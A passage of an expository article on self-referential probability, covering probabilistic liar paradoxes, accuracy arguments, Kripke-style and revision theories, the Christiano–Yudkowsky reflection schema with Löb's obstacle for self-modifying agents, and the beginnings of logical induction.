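| Pr(Pr(A) = 1) = 1 → Pr(A) = 1 | Whoever is certain of being certain is certain | Yes |
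| If the system proves A, then Pr(A) = 1, for all A | Everything the system proves has probability 1 | No |

The proof for the top row uses a liar sentence with a threshold of 1 instead of 1/2.

1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence λ that RKf proves equivalent to "Pr(λ) is not 1". So RKf also proves that if Pr(λ) = 1, then λ is false.
2. By Necessitation, this conditional has probability 1. When a conditional has probability 1, its second part is at least as probable as its first. So if "Pr(λ) = 1" has probability 1, then not-λ does too.
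3. By the new axiom, if λ has probability 1, then "Pr(λ) = 1" has probability 1.
4. Putting these together, if λ has probability 1, then so does not-λ. But the two probabilities sum to 1, so λ does not have probability 1.
5. That λ does not have probability 1 is equivalent to λ. The system has therefore proved λ.
6. By Necessitation, λ has probability 1, which contradicts step 4.

Step 6 applies Necessitation to a sentence that the system proved using the new axiom. This is allowed only if the principle is an axiom, so that the system is certain of whatever follows from it. Cieśliński and colleagues point out that the proof does not rule out a system whose credences merely happen to satisfy the principle. Such a system would be less than certain of λ. Since λ and "Pr(λ) < 1" have the same probability, it would also be less than certain that it is less than certain of λ. So a coherent system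 might be aware of all its certainties, but only if it is not fully aware of at least one of its uncertainties.

The one principle that survives is that if a system is certain that it is certain of something, then it is in fact certain of it. A system can consistently assume this about itself, but not that it is always right when it is certain that it is unsure of something.

The last row of the table is the most surprising. Necessitation already gives each theorem probability 1, one at a time, yet adding the general statement that all theorems have probability 1 makes the system inconsistent. This happens even though the statement seems weaker than what Gödel's second theorem forbids, because it makes theorems certain without making them true. Suppose that a system S extends RKf and proves the general statement. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence D equivalent to "S proves D, but D does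 not have probability 1". The general statement contradicts D, so S proves not-D, and by Necessitation D has probability 0. By the general statement, D would have probability 1 if S proved it, so S proves that it has no proof of D. Since an inconsistent system proves everything, S has thereby proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, a system of this kind can do that only if it is inconsistent.

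### Self-Respect and weaker rules

Self-Respect is the rule that P(q | P(q) = x) = x. Van Fraassen described it as the uncontroversial part of his Reflection principle, and many philosophers have treated it as a law of rational credence. Cieśliński and colleagues prove that RKf cannot consistently include it either. The statement Pr(λ) = 1 is equivalent to not-λ. Conditional on Pr(λ) = 1, λ has probability 1 by Self-Respect, but conditional on not-λ, it has probability 0. The only way to avoid this conflict is to give the statement Pr(λ) = 1 probability 0. But then λ has probability 1, and by Necessitation so does the statement Pr(λ) = 1, which contradicts the probability of 0 it was just given.

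Reflection over time has a related problem. Suppose a woman learns nothing between today and tomorrow and keeps the same credences. If she obeys van Fraassen's Reflection and reasons by the rules of RKf, she cannot be certain today that her credences will stay the same.

Schechter shows how little the contradiction needs, in *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles*. Write Cr for the ideally rational credence. The principle is

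Cr(A and Cr(A) = 0) = 0

which means that a rational person gives no credence to "it is raining, and the rational credence in rain is zero". Now let L be a sentence provably equivalent to Cr(L) = 0. Putting L for A turns the conjunction into "L and L", so the rational credence in L is 0. But that is equivalent to L, so this reasoning has proved L, and a sentence that one has proved should not have a credence of 0.

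This argument does not assume that every sentence is either true or false, and it does not use proof by contradiction, so some popular treatments of the ordinary liar paradox do not block it. It also applies to Elga's revised principle from the previous section, which implies Schechter's principle if the possible ideal credence functions can be listed one by one. The information Elga added makes no difference, because conditioning cannot raise a credence of 0. Schechter thinks that rejecting a principle this weak would come close to giving up the search for any acceptable rule of this type.

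### Can incoherence be more accurate?

Many philosophers defend coherence by appeal to accuracy. For any incoherent credences, there are coherent ones with a lower Brier score however things turn out, so incoherence is needlessly inaccurate. Caie argued that this defence fails for π because the agent's own credence determines whether π is true. A credence of 1 in π would be perfectly accurate if π were true, but π is false whenever the agent has that credence. He therefore proposed judging credences only by the inaccuracy the agent would have if she adopted them.

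The table adds up the squared errors for π and its negation.

| Credence in π | Credence in not-π | π is | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | true | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | false | 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | false | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | false | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 |

The best coherent choice is a credence of 0.5 in both π and its negation, which gives a loss of 0.50. But π is then false and its negation true, so the agent can halve her loss by raising her credence in the negation to 1. No other pair does as well, though a credence just below 0.5 in π and 0 in its negation comes close to a loss of 0.25. By Caie's measure, the most accurate credences therefore sum to 1.5.

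In *Self-Referential Probability*, Campbell-Moore (2016) replies that the same measure has much stranger consequences, such as sometimes requiring different credences in logically equivalent sentences. Suppose the agent also has a credence in "it is not the case that not-π". This sentence is false whenever π is, but its truth does not depend on the agent's credence in it, so she minimises her loss by giving it a credence of 0 while keeping a credence of 0.5 in π.

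The measure can even require negative credences. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when the agent's credence in it is above −0.01 and no higher than 0.5. If negative credences are allowed, her best choice is −0.01, which makes the sentence false and gives a penalty of 0.0001. If her credence must be between 0 and 1, her best choice is 0.5, which makes the sentence true and gives a penalty of 0.25.

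Campbell-Moore also shows that the measure sometimes requires an agent to fail at introspection. This is a problem for Caie, who wanted to give up coherence to keep introspection. She concludes that his modification should be rejected, and that an agent should instead judge possible credences by how accurate they look from the standpoint of her current credences. As for betting arguments, she thinks agents should not bet according to their credences on sentences like π.

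A case devised by Hilary Greaves suggests why Caie's measure goes wrong. Emily can see a child playing in front of her, and ten more children, who can read her mind, are in a summerhouse. If she is certain that the child in front of her is there, each of the ten has a 1/2 chance of coming out. The best she can then do is give each of them a credence of 0.5, for a total loss of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she instead gives the first child's presence a credence of 0, all ten will certainly come out, so she can give each of them a credence of 1 and lose only 1, on the child in front of her. A measure that counts the effects of her credences on the world therefore favours denying what she can plainly see.

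Jason Konek and Benjamin Levinstein respond by separating the act of adopting a credence from the state of having it. One can judge the act by its effects, but should judge the state by how well it fits the world as it is. On this view, the table above shows which credences Caie's agent would benefit from adopting, not that incoherent credences are rational.

Caie has made a parallel argument about calibration, which Anna Mahtani discusses in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*. Suppose Annie gives a credence of 0.4 to any number of sentences like π. All of them are then true, so the observed frequency of truths is 100%. If she gives them all 0.6, the frequency is 0%. No credence would make Annie calibrated on these sentences. Mahtani suggests asking whether the credences could be calibrated in themselves, apart from Annie's having them. Caie answers that it is hard to see why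 this would matter unless calibration is a goal people ought to strive for.

He shows that the usual argument for coherence assumes that facts do not depend on what the agent believes. Emily's case suggests that, when this assumption fails, simply counting the effects of each credence is a poor replacement.

### When someone can read the credence

An agent can face the same problem without any arithmetic if someone can detect her credence and act on it. In another example adapted from Greaves, Alice is hoping for a promotion and cannot hide what she thinks. Her insecure boss will promote her exactly if her credence that she will be promoted is below 1/2, so "Alice will be promoted" behaves just like π.

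The problem depends on the details of the boss's rule. In Greaves's original version, the chance of promotion is 1 minus Alice's credence, so a credence of 0.5 matches the chance exactly. The sharp threshold removes this solution. Reversing the rule also removes the problem. Campbell-Moore describes someone who will manage a handstand exactly if her credence that she will manage it is at least 0.5. Whether she is certain of success or certain of failure, she will be right. A later section covers forecasts that change the events they predict.

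Alice must also know the rule, because if she has no idea how her boss decides, she can give the promotion any credence without contradicting herself. Andy Egan and Adam Elga argued in 2005 that a rational person in her position should never come to believe the rule, because she would then believe that her own considered opinion is reliably wrong. On their view, Alice should not believe it even if a trustworthy colleague explained it to her. This advice cannot be applied to π, because the equivalence between π and P(π) < 1/2 is a theorem of arithmetic.

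### Ways out and what they cost

The most direct response is to ban such sentences. Alfred Tarski's treatment of truth suggests doing this with a hierarchy of languages. The lowest language does not mention probability, the next can express probabilities only for sentences of the lowest, and so on. No language can describe the probability of its own sentences, so π cannot be written in any of them. Many logicians get a similar effect within one language by treating "the probability that … is at least r" as an operator, like "not", which forms a new sentence from an old one.

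In *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, Campbell-Moore (2015) argues that both methods exclude too much. Neither can easily express "Annie is certain that Billy has some non-extremal degrees of belief", because this covers all of Billy's beliefs, whatever their subject. Ordinary speakers also use one notion of credence for every sentence, not a separate one for each level.

Whether a sentence refers to itself can depend on facts the speaker does not know. Suppose Smith, a candidate for prime minister, announces on election day that he does not have high credence in anything the next prime minister says that day. If Smith wins, his remark refers to itself, but a logician could not have excluded it in advance on the basis of its grammar.

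Campbell-Moore's own proposal keeps these sentences but does not give all of them a single probability. It adapts Saul Kripke's theory of truth, which evaluates sentences in stages, starting with those that mention neither truth nor probability. Suppose someone draws a blue ball from an urn of 30 yellow, 30 blue and 30 red balls, and tells the agent only that it is not yellow. The first stage settles the colour of the ball in each possible situation. The second settles that the agent's credence in blue is 1/2, and the third that she is certain she has that credence. The procedure never reverses an evaluation and eventually reaches a fixed point, where another stage would add nothing.

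π still has no value at that point. To evaluate it, one must know its probability, and that depends on how one has already evaluated it. For sentences that remain open in some situations, the theory gives a range. If a sentence is true in situations with a total probability of 1/3, false in another 1/3 and open in the rest, its probability lies between 1/3 and 2/3. For π the range is from 0 to 1.

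The theory also includes a form of introspection, which Campbell-Moore restates using truth. If it is true that P(A) is at least r, then the agent is certain that P(A) is at least r. Here "true" covers only what the procedure has settled, so the principle requires nothing for π. However, the theory gives up part of coherence. Since π is open, "π or not π" is open as well, and its probability also ranges from 0 to 1, although the ordinary laws of probability require it to be exactly 1.

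Revision theory, which Campbell-Moore develops from work by Hannes Leitgeb, keeps classical logic and the ordinary laws of probability. It starts from an arbitrary guess about which sentences are true and revises it repeatedly. In one version, the probability of a sentence at each stage is the share of earlier stages at which it was true. Suppose π is true at the first stage. Its probability is then 1, so it is false at the second stage. The probability falls to 1/2, so π is still false at the third stage. It then falls to 1/3, so π is true at the fourth. As the process continues, the probability approaches 1/2, but π keeps switching between true and false.

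The limit is not stable either, because a probability of exactly 1/2 makes π false. Campbell-Moore extends the sequence beyond all the finite stages and concedes that it is hard to single out any interpretation in it as the correct one. Introspection must also fail wherever the credences are coherent and the equivalence is certain, by the argument from the two cases.

Another response is to suspend judgement. Every precise credence in π gives the agent a reason to change it, so Bowen argues that the agent should not have one. This is different from having a credence of 1/2, which would make π false. Bowen represents suspended judgement by a set of credence functions that disagree about π, and treats the whole set as the agent's attitude. This weakens coherence less than Caie's proposal does, because every function in the set can obey the laws of probability. For example, they can all give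 "π or not π" a probability of 1, even though they disagree about π.

A variant of Campbell-Moore's Kripke-style theory works naturally with sets of probability functions, which she takes as a new argument for imprecise credences. People usually defend imprecise credences as a response to limited evidence, but here the agent may know everything relevant about how π works and still need them.

The difficulty returns if a sentence can refer to the agent's set of credence functions. Consider the sentence "not every function in my set gives this sentence at least 1/2". If the agent suspends judgement, with some functions above 1/2 and some below, the sentence is true. She can work this out, so she should be certain of it. But if every function gives it a credence of 1, it is false. Logicians call this a revenge problem. Bowen answers that it should be indeterminate which set of credences the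 agent has, and represents this by a set of sets. A new sentence can then refer to that indeterminacy, and Bowen gives the same answer at the next level, without end. Christiano and colleagues avoid these levels by not requiring a system to know its credences exactly, which lets it keep one coherent credence in every sentence.

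## Almost exact self-knowledge: the reflection schema of Christiano and colleagues

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed in 2013 that a coherent system can know its own credences to any finite precision, even if its language contains the probabilistic liar. The result came out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the mathematics of safe AI. It was prompted by a problem about machines that act only on what they can prove. Before such a machine rewrote its own code or built a better machine to take over its work, it would need grounds for believing whatever the new machine will prove. Martin Löb's theorem, published in 1955, makes such grounds hard to find.

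### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal system that contains arithmetic, and write □A for the arithmetical sentence expressing that T proves A. Anyone who reasons by the rules of T presumably thinks that its proofs are correct, and so accepts □A → A for every A. Löb's theorem limits how much of this T itself can prove:

If T ⊢ □A → A, then T ⊢ A

So T can prove that a proof of A would be correct only if it can prove A anyway.

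*Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* (2014) introduces the proof with a joke about the sentence "If this sentence is true, Santa Claus exists". Suppose the sentence is true. Then its condition holds, so Santa Claus exists. This reasoning proves what the sentence asserts, so the sentence is true and Santa Claus exists. The serious version replaces truth with provability and Santa Claus with A. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L such that T proves L ↔ (□L → A). Now suppose that T also proves □A → A.

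1. If T proves L, it also proves □L → A, which is equivalent to L. It proves □L too, because it can check its own proof of L. Together these give a proof of A. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □A.
2. Since T proves □A → A, it also proves □L → A.
3. But □L → A is equivalent to L, so T has proved L.
4. T can check that proof, so it proves □L.
5. From steps 2 and 4, T proves A.

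Only step 2 uses the assumption that T proves □A → A. If the argument worked without this assumption, it would prove every sentence, including false ones. If A is 0 = 1, then □A → A amounts to the statement that T is consistent, and the theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The obstacle also arises outside mathematical proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which economists and computer scientists use to model agents, become inconsistent once they contain self-referential sentences. The obstacle also arises for reasoners with limited memory and speed, for which *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem.

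### Trusting a successor's proofs

Suppose a machine that uses T will replace itself only if it can prove that its successor's conclusions will be true. It cannot check the successor's proofs one at a time, because the successor has not produced them yet. As *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out, the machine must affirm in advance every theorem its successor might prove. If the successor also uses T, this means proving □A → A for every A. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove every A, including the false ones.

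The machine can endorse a successor that uses a weaker system, but that successor could endorse only one that is weaker still. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes the result as a sequence of agents in which each can prove fewer statements than the one before. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied agents that would approve the construction of agents very like themselves, so that the design repeats like a tile. Some constructions achieve this without letting the agents' deductive power fall below a fixed level, but under the most obvious design, each agent can approve only weaker successors.

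### Certainty about open intervals

Christiano and colleagues replaced proofs with probabilities. They added a symbol P to the language of T to stand for the system's own credence function. From here on, P(φ) is the credence the system actually has in φ, and P(⌜φ⌝) is the expression for that credence inside the system's sentences. The reflection schema requires, for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

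if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1

Here φ may itself contain the symbol P. If the system's credence in rain is 0.7, the system must be certain that this credence is between 0.69 and 0.71, and also between 0.6999 and 0.7001. It need not be certain that the credence is exactly 0.7.

The schema also works in the other direction:

if P(a ≤ P(⌜φ⌝) ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b

If the system's real credence were above b, the system would be certain of that and would give zero probability to the credence being b or less. The same reasoning applies if the credence were below a. So if the system gives any positive probability to its credence lying in the closed interval [a, b], the credence does lie there.

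Strict inequalities make this possible. If a credence lies strictly between two bounds, a good enough approximation will confirm that it does. But if a credence is exactly 0.3, no approximation, however close, can rule out that it is slightly less. One of the paper's authors accepted this as a modest limitation in the discussion of Yudkowsky's announcement, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, since programmers do not rely on exact comparisons between decimal numbers either.

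Christiano and colleagues also explain why they preferred probabilities to a third truth value for paradoxical sentences. They object, in an excerpt reproduced in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, that the third value spreads to many useful statements about the system itself, and that the language has no way to test which sentences lack a truth value. Their schema gives every sentence a definite probability. Christiano and colleagues see little harm in treating paradoxical sentences this way, since most meaningful claims already have probabilities between 0 and 1.

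### "My probability is below 0.3"

Let G be a sentence for which T proves

G ↔ P(⌜G⌝) < 0.3

If P(G) were below 0.3, the system would be certain of this. By coherence, it would then be certain of G, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were above 0.3, the system would be certain of that, and P(G) would be 0. The only remaining value is 0.3.

A credence of 0.3 in G leads to no contradiction. Under the schema, the system is certain that this credence is between 0.29 and 0.31, between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and so on for every open interval around 0.3. The schema does not determine the probability that the credence is below 0.3, because every such interval includes numbers on both sides of 0.3. But G is equivalent to the claim that the credence is below 0.3, so coherence requires that claim to have probability 0.3 too. The schema does not determine how the remaining 0.7 is divided between "exactly 0.3" and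 "slightly above".

If the schema used ≤ instead of <, the system would have to be certain that its credence in G was at least 0.3. G would then have probability 0, and the contradiction from the previous section would return.

Part of the paradox remains. The system gives G a probability of 1 on the supposition that its credence in G is even slightly below 0.3. It therefore still violates Self-Respect, the rule that if a system supposes its credence in a claim is x, its credence in the claim under that supposition should be x. The violation occurs only when the system supposes something about its credence that it could not detect at any finite precision.

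### Why such an assignment exists

The schema is easy to satisfy for a single sentence, but it has to hold for every sentence at once, including sentences about the probabilities of other sentences. In the existence proof, the problem becomes a search for a fixed point.

The sentences of the language can be listed, so an assignment of probabilities to them can be treated as a point with one coordinate, between 0 and 1, for each sentence. The space consists of the coherent assignments that give every axiom of T probability 1. It is not empty, because T is consistent and so has a model, a structure in which all its axioms are true. Giving probability 1 to every sentence true in the model and 0 to every other sentence is coherent. The space is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two assignments in it is also in it. It is also compact, which here means that any sequence of assignments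 in the space has a subsequence that converges, coordinate by coordinate, to an assignment in the space.

The map sends each assignment P to the set of all assignments Q that describe P correctly, meaning that Q gives probability 1 to every true open-interval statement about P. Q need not yet describe itself correctly. At least one such Q always exists. It can be constructed by taking a model of T, interpreting the symbol P as the actual assignment P, and giving probability 1 to every sentence that is then true. The axioms of T do not mention the symbol, so they cannot conflict with any choice of P. Any weighted average of two correct descriptions is also correct, so the set is convex.

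**Limits.** Suppose assignments P₁, P₂, … converge to P, and correct descriptions of them, Q₁, Q₂, …, converge to Q. If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then so does Pₙ(φ) for all large enough n. For those n, Qₙ assigns probability 1 to the statement that the probability of φ is strictly between a and b, so Q does too. Therefore Q describes P correctly. This step would fail with ≤ in place of <, because values above b can converge to b.

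**The fixed point.** Kakutani's fixed-point theorem applies to maps that assign to each point of a compact convex space a non-empty convex set of points in that space. If the map respects limits in the way just described, some point belongs to the set assigned to it. Here, that point is an assignment that describes itself correctly, so it obeys the reflection schema.

The coordinate for G shows what happens:

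| P(G) | Values of Q(G) that a correct description allows |
|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 1 |
| Exactly 0.3 | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| Above 0.3 | 0 |

The value 0.3 is the only one included among its own matches, so it is the only fixed point. If a description had to be exact, the middle row would allow only 0, and there would be no fixed point.

The theorem guarantees that at least one reflective assignment exists, but it doesn't show how to find one, and there can be many. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* considers truth-teller sentences, which are true exactly when their own probability is above some threshold. For a threshold of 0.3, the schema rules out every probability except 0, 0.3 and 1, but its basic argument does not determine which of these three the sentence has.

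### A false certainty and non-standard numbers

Raising the threshold to 1 gives the sentence λ from the previous section:

λ ↔ P(⌜λ⌝) < 1

If P(λ) were below 1, the system would be certain that it was, and hence certain of λ, which is a contradiction. So P(λ) is 1. But the system is then also certain that its credence in λ is below 1, which is false. The coherent system described in the previous section could recognise all its certainties only by missing some of its uncertainties. A system that obeys the schema instead recognises every uncertainty but wrongly takes its credence in λ to be very slightly below 1.

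"Very slightly" here means by a positive amount smaller than 1/n for every whole number n. By the schema, the system is certain that its credence in λ is above 0.9, above 0.99, and above every other fraction below 1. It is also certain that the credence is below 1. No ordinary number meets all these conditions, because none is that close to 1 without equalling it.

Such gaps exist in non-standard models of arithmetic, which satisfy the usual axioms but contain extra "whole numbers" larger than every ordinary one. If N is one of these extra numbers, 1/N is a gap of the required size. A coherent assignment amounts to a weighting of models, in which the probability of a sentence is the total weight of the models where it is true. Each condition on λ has probability 1, so the probability that they all hold together is also 1. A reflective assignment therefore puts all its weight on non-standard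 models.

That argument relies on countable additivity, the rule that if every statement in an infinite list is certain, then it is also certain that they are all true together. Without the rule, one can spread the same probabilities over standard models, as in choosing a whole number at random with no number favoured. The gap would then be some ordinary fraction, but for each n the system would be certain that the gap is smaller than 1/n. Either way, the probabilities of particular sentences stay the same, so the non-standard models matter mainly if one wants to read the assignment as opinions about the actual whole numbers.

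### The system cannot believe the schema about itself

The reflection schema is a statement about the system, and the system's own language can express it. Let R be the sentence "P is coherent, and for every sentence and every pair of fractions, P obeys the reflection schema". If the system is coherent and obeys the schema, its credence in R must be 0. The sentence λ is enough to prove this.

1. Reason inside T, and assume R. If P(⌜λ⌝) were below 1, then by the schema P would give probability 1 to "P(⌜λ⌝) < 1". That sentence is equivalent to λ, so by coherence P(⌜λ⌝) would be 1 after all. So P(⌜λ⌝) is 1, and λ is false.
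2. T has therefore proved "if R, then not λ", and the system gives this conditional probability 1.
3. The system also gives λ probability 1, as the previous argument established.
4. So it gives R probability 0.

A probability of 0 is worse than a low one, because updating on evidence cannot raise it. Researchers at MIRI had hoped to build a system that gave its own reflection principle a small positive probability and then strengthened its self-trust by repeatedly conditioning on that principle. The proof rules this out for the full schema.

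An assignment can give R probability 1 if it does not have to satisfy the schema itself. To construct one, we interpret the symbol P as a reflective assignment and give probability 1 to every sentence that is true under that interpretation. The new assignment then gives probability 1 to the claim that P is coherent and reflective. The claim is true, but P refers to the original assignment, not the new one.

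### Does the schema depend on an outside language?

When the draft appeared, one reader of Yudkowsky's post suspected that the draft had reintroduced Tarski's hierarchy of languages in a different way. The reader objected that the draft had not shown the assignment to be definable in the system's own language, and suggested that the theorem might be trivial because an assignment using only the values 0 and 1 might satisfy it.

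The second complaint exposed an error in the theorem's statement, which applied the schema only to sentences without the symbol P. The proof already covered every sentence, and Christiano and colleagues corrected the statement. When the schema also covers self-referential sentences, the probabilities cannot all be 0 or 1, because G must have probability 0.3.

Definability took longer. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* answers a question from Christiano by giving a formula that defines an assignment and proving that the assignment obeys the schema for that very formula. No special symbol is needed. The difficulty is that T might now prove facts about the formula that contradict what a correct description would have to include. The definition prevents this with a trick:

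1. Search for a proof in T that the assignment does not behave in some particular way, specified for finitely many sentences. If the search finds one, behave in exactly that way.
2. If there is no such proof, follow a reflective assignment.

A proof of the first kind would make T wrong about the formula, and T could prove this, which would make it inconsistent. So if T is consistent, there is no such proof and the second step applies. The drawback is that T can prove almost nothing specific about the assignment, which makes T less useful to an agent that wants to reason about its own beliefs. A commenter on the post thought this mattered little, because the agent could learn such facts by observing its own probabilities.

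The assignment is limit-computable. A program can print successive estimates of each probability that eventually settle at the right value, but nobody can tell in general when they have settled. A fully computable assignment is impossible, with or without the schema. Suppose a program could calculate coherent probabilities to any precision. It could then run on each sentence until its estimate excluded either 0 or 1. This would sort all sentences into two groups, with every provable sentence in the group that excludes 0 and every refutable one in the group that excludes 1. For a system as strong as Peano arithmetic, no program can separate provable sentences from refutable ones in this way.

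*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) finds the same boundary without requiring self-knowledge. It constructs coherent probabilities at the limit-computable level, starting from the fact that Peano arithmetic can define a complete and consistent extension of itself. But Tarski's theorem rules out definable probabilities that must match the standard model of arithmetic, so a definable reflective assignment could not have matched that model in any case.

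The reader's objection therefore holds only for the general claim that the system is reflective. In Tarski's hierarchy, the lower language cannot express any claim about its own truth. Here the system can express every claim about its own probabilities, gives each one a probability, and assigns probability 1 to every true open-interval statement. But it disbelieves the general claim, so any argument that relies on the system being reflective has to be made from outside it.

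### Being right on average

A weaker condition allows a system to believe in its own reflectiveness. Write E[X] for the system's expectation of a quantity X, meaning its average value weighted by probability. The new condition is

E[E[⌜X⌝]] = E[X]

for quantities that T can define and place within bounds. It resembles the expectation form of van Fraassen's Reflection, but applies to a single moment. The system's estimate of its own estimate must be right on average, though it may give high probability to values that are too high or too low if they balance.

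Some assignments satisfy this condition and also give probability 1 to the claim that they do. The proof uses Kakutani's theorem again, but a matching assignment must now both describe the original correctly on average and give the claim of reflectiveness a high probability, which rises to 1 as the original approaches being reflective. One can meet both requirements by mixing an assignment that is certain of the claim with another whose errors cancel the first one's, a cancellation that the original schema does not allow.

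The cost is visible in G. Suppose the system has a credence of 0.4 in G, gives probability 0.4 to this credence being 0.25, and gives 0.6 to its being 0.5. The average is

0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4

The system also assigns probability 0.4 to the sentence's probability being below 0.3, as coherence requires. The condition therefore holds for this sentence, although neither of the values the system considers possible is the true one. Under the original schema, the system could not be wrong about this value by even a thousandth.

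### Löb's theorem with probabilities

One possible probabilistic version of Löb's theorem is that if a system is certain that A holds whenever it gives A a probability of at least 90%, then it must be certain of A. If reflective systems had to obey such a theorem, Löb's obstacle to self-trust would largely remain. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically.

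The sentence 0 = 1 is a counterexample to the probabilistic version. Its probability is 0, so by the schema the system is certain that this probability is below 10%. It is therefore certain of the conditional "if I give 0 = 1 a probability of at least 90%, then 0 = 1", because it is certain that the first part is false. But it does not believe that 0 = 1. T cannot prove the corresponding conditional about proofs, because it cannot prove that 0 = 1 has no proof.

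*Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* shows where Löb's proof fails. Let L now be equivalent to "if L has probability above 0, then A has probability 1". Suppose L has positive probability. The system is then certain that L has positive probability, so it gives some probability to A having probability 1. By the schema, A has probability 1. Hence either L has probability 0 or A has probability 1, which is what L states.

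The next step in Löb's argument would be that the system is certain of L. The schema does not justify that step, because L uses the exact values 0 and 1 and the schema guarantees certainty only about open intervals. If A has a probability below 1, the system must give L probability 0, even though L is true. Replacing 0 and 1 with nearby values does not repair the proof, because one step needs strict inequalities where another needs non-strict ones.

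*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) suggests that being able to revise conclusions may matter as much as precision. It considers an estimator that draws provisional conclusions from arguments and can withdraw them later. If such an estimator trusts itself, it should raise its estimate of a quantity when it learns that a good argument for a high value exists, even before seeing the argument. Löb's theorem does not seem to prevent this, because the estimator can lower its estimate again if a better argument turns up, whereas a formally proved conclusion cannot be withdrawn.

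### What self-modifying agents would still need

When Yudkowsky announced the result, he said that it did not remove the obstacle for self-modifying machines. Removing it would require a version that a computer could run, and a worked example of an agent using that version to approve a successor. The first readers soon found that an agent's decisions raise a separate difficulty.

One reader described an agent with two options. Option A pays 10 if a certain sentence is false and nothing if it is true, while option B always pays 5. The sentence is true exactly when the agent's credence in it is below 0.1, so a reflective agent gives it 0.1 and should expect 9 from option A. Yet the agent can apparently satisfy the reflection schema and still be certain to choose B. It gives choosing A probability 0, but in its own language that probability may be positive and smaller than every ordinary fraction.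 The probability that it chooses A and the sentence is true may be equally small, and the schema does not limit the ratio of this second probability to the first. If the ratio is above one half, the agent expects A to pay less than 5. It then chooses B, which confirms its belief that it would never choose A. Knowing its credences with arbitrary precision therefore does not determine what an agent should expect from an action it is certain not to take. Another reader had found similar failures.

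Demski and colleagues note that Armstrong's observation removed an obstacle but did not show that any agent would approve its successors. They sketch basic results showing such approval for agents that maximise expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses its whole policy in advance instead of deciding afresh after each observation. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) calls probabilistic reflection a partial way round the Löbian obstacle. For self-improving machines, this approach replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

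Coherence itself makes it difficult to build a version that runs on a computer. As *Inductive Coherence* (2016) points out, a coherent assignment gives probability 1 to every theorem, including every true statement of the form "this program outputs 7", so it can never be uncertain about the result of a calculation. A real machine often has to assign probabilities to results before it has finished calculating them, including when those results are its own probabilities.

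## Learning one's own probabilities: logical inductors

Until someone calculates the 87,653rd digit of π, a sensible credence that it is a 7 is about 10%. A coherent system cannot have that credence, because it can never be uncertain about the result of a calculation. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a weaker standard for a reasoner that is still calculating. A reasoner that meets this standard revises its credences day by day and becomes coherent only in the limit, but learns to predict its own credences along the way.

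The standard is a weakened form of the betting argument for coherence. The philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that a bookmaker can guarantee a profit just by knowing a logical fact that the other person doesn't. If someone sells a bet on the digit for 10 cents to a bookmaker who has looked it up, they will lose money but have not been irrational. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore restrict how much the bookmaker can calculate and rule out only profits that grow without limit.

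### A market in logical sentences

The reasoner publishes a price for every sentence each day. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents expresses a credence of 0.7. The reasoner has to buy and sell at its own prices. A slow theorem prover adds each sentence it proves to a list. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.

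A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy each day. The strategy is a formula that turns the prices so far, including today's, into orders to buy or sell. The program must run in polynomial time, which means its running time on day n is at most a constant multiple of some fixed power of n, such as n³. The formula must be continuous in the prices, so a tiny change in a price can cause only a tiny change in an order.

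Most shares in the market have not paid out yet, and some never will. A trader's plausible values on a given day are therefore what its holdings would be worth under each way of labelling the sentences true or false that fits the sentences proved so far and the ordinary meanings of "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if its plausible values never fall below some fixed level but rise without limit. A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

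Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and the theorem prover lists it on day 10. A trader who buys one share a day has spent $4.50 by day 9, which is the most it could plausibly have lost. From day 10 each share is worth $1, so the trader is n/2 dollars ahead after n days and exploits the market.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B, and shares in A and B cost 20 and 30 cents, so ten of each cost $5. Once "A or B" is on the list, every remaining labelling makes at least one of them true, so the shares are worth at least $10. The trader only has to detect that the two prices are inconsistent, and doesn't have to estimate how likely A or B is.

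If the price of a sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader who never held more than one share could profit forever by buying low and selling high. A logical inductor rules this out, so the price of each sentence settles at a limit. Similar arguments show that the limits are coherent.

### Why traders must respond smoothly

Let χ be the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 0.8", which exists by the diagonal lemma. Suppose a trader could buy one share of χ whenever the price is below 80 cents, and sell one otherwise. If the price is below 80 cents, χ is true and the trader gains more than 20 cents. If the price is 80 cents or more, χ is false and the trader keeps the full sale price. The trader profits at every price, so it could exploit any market.

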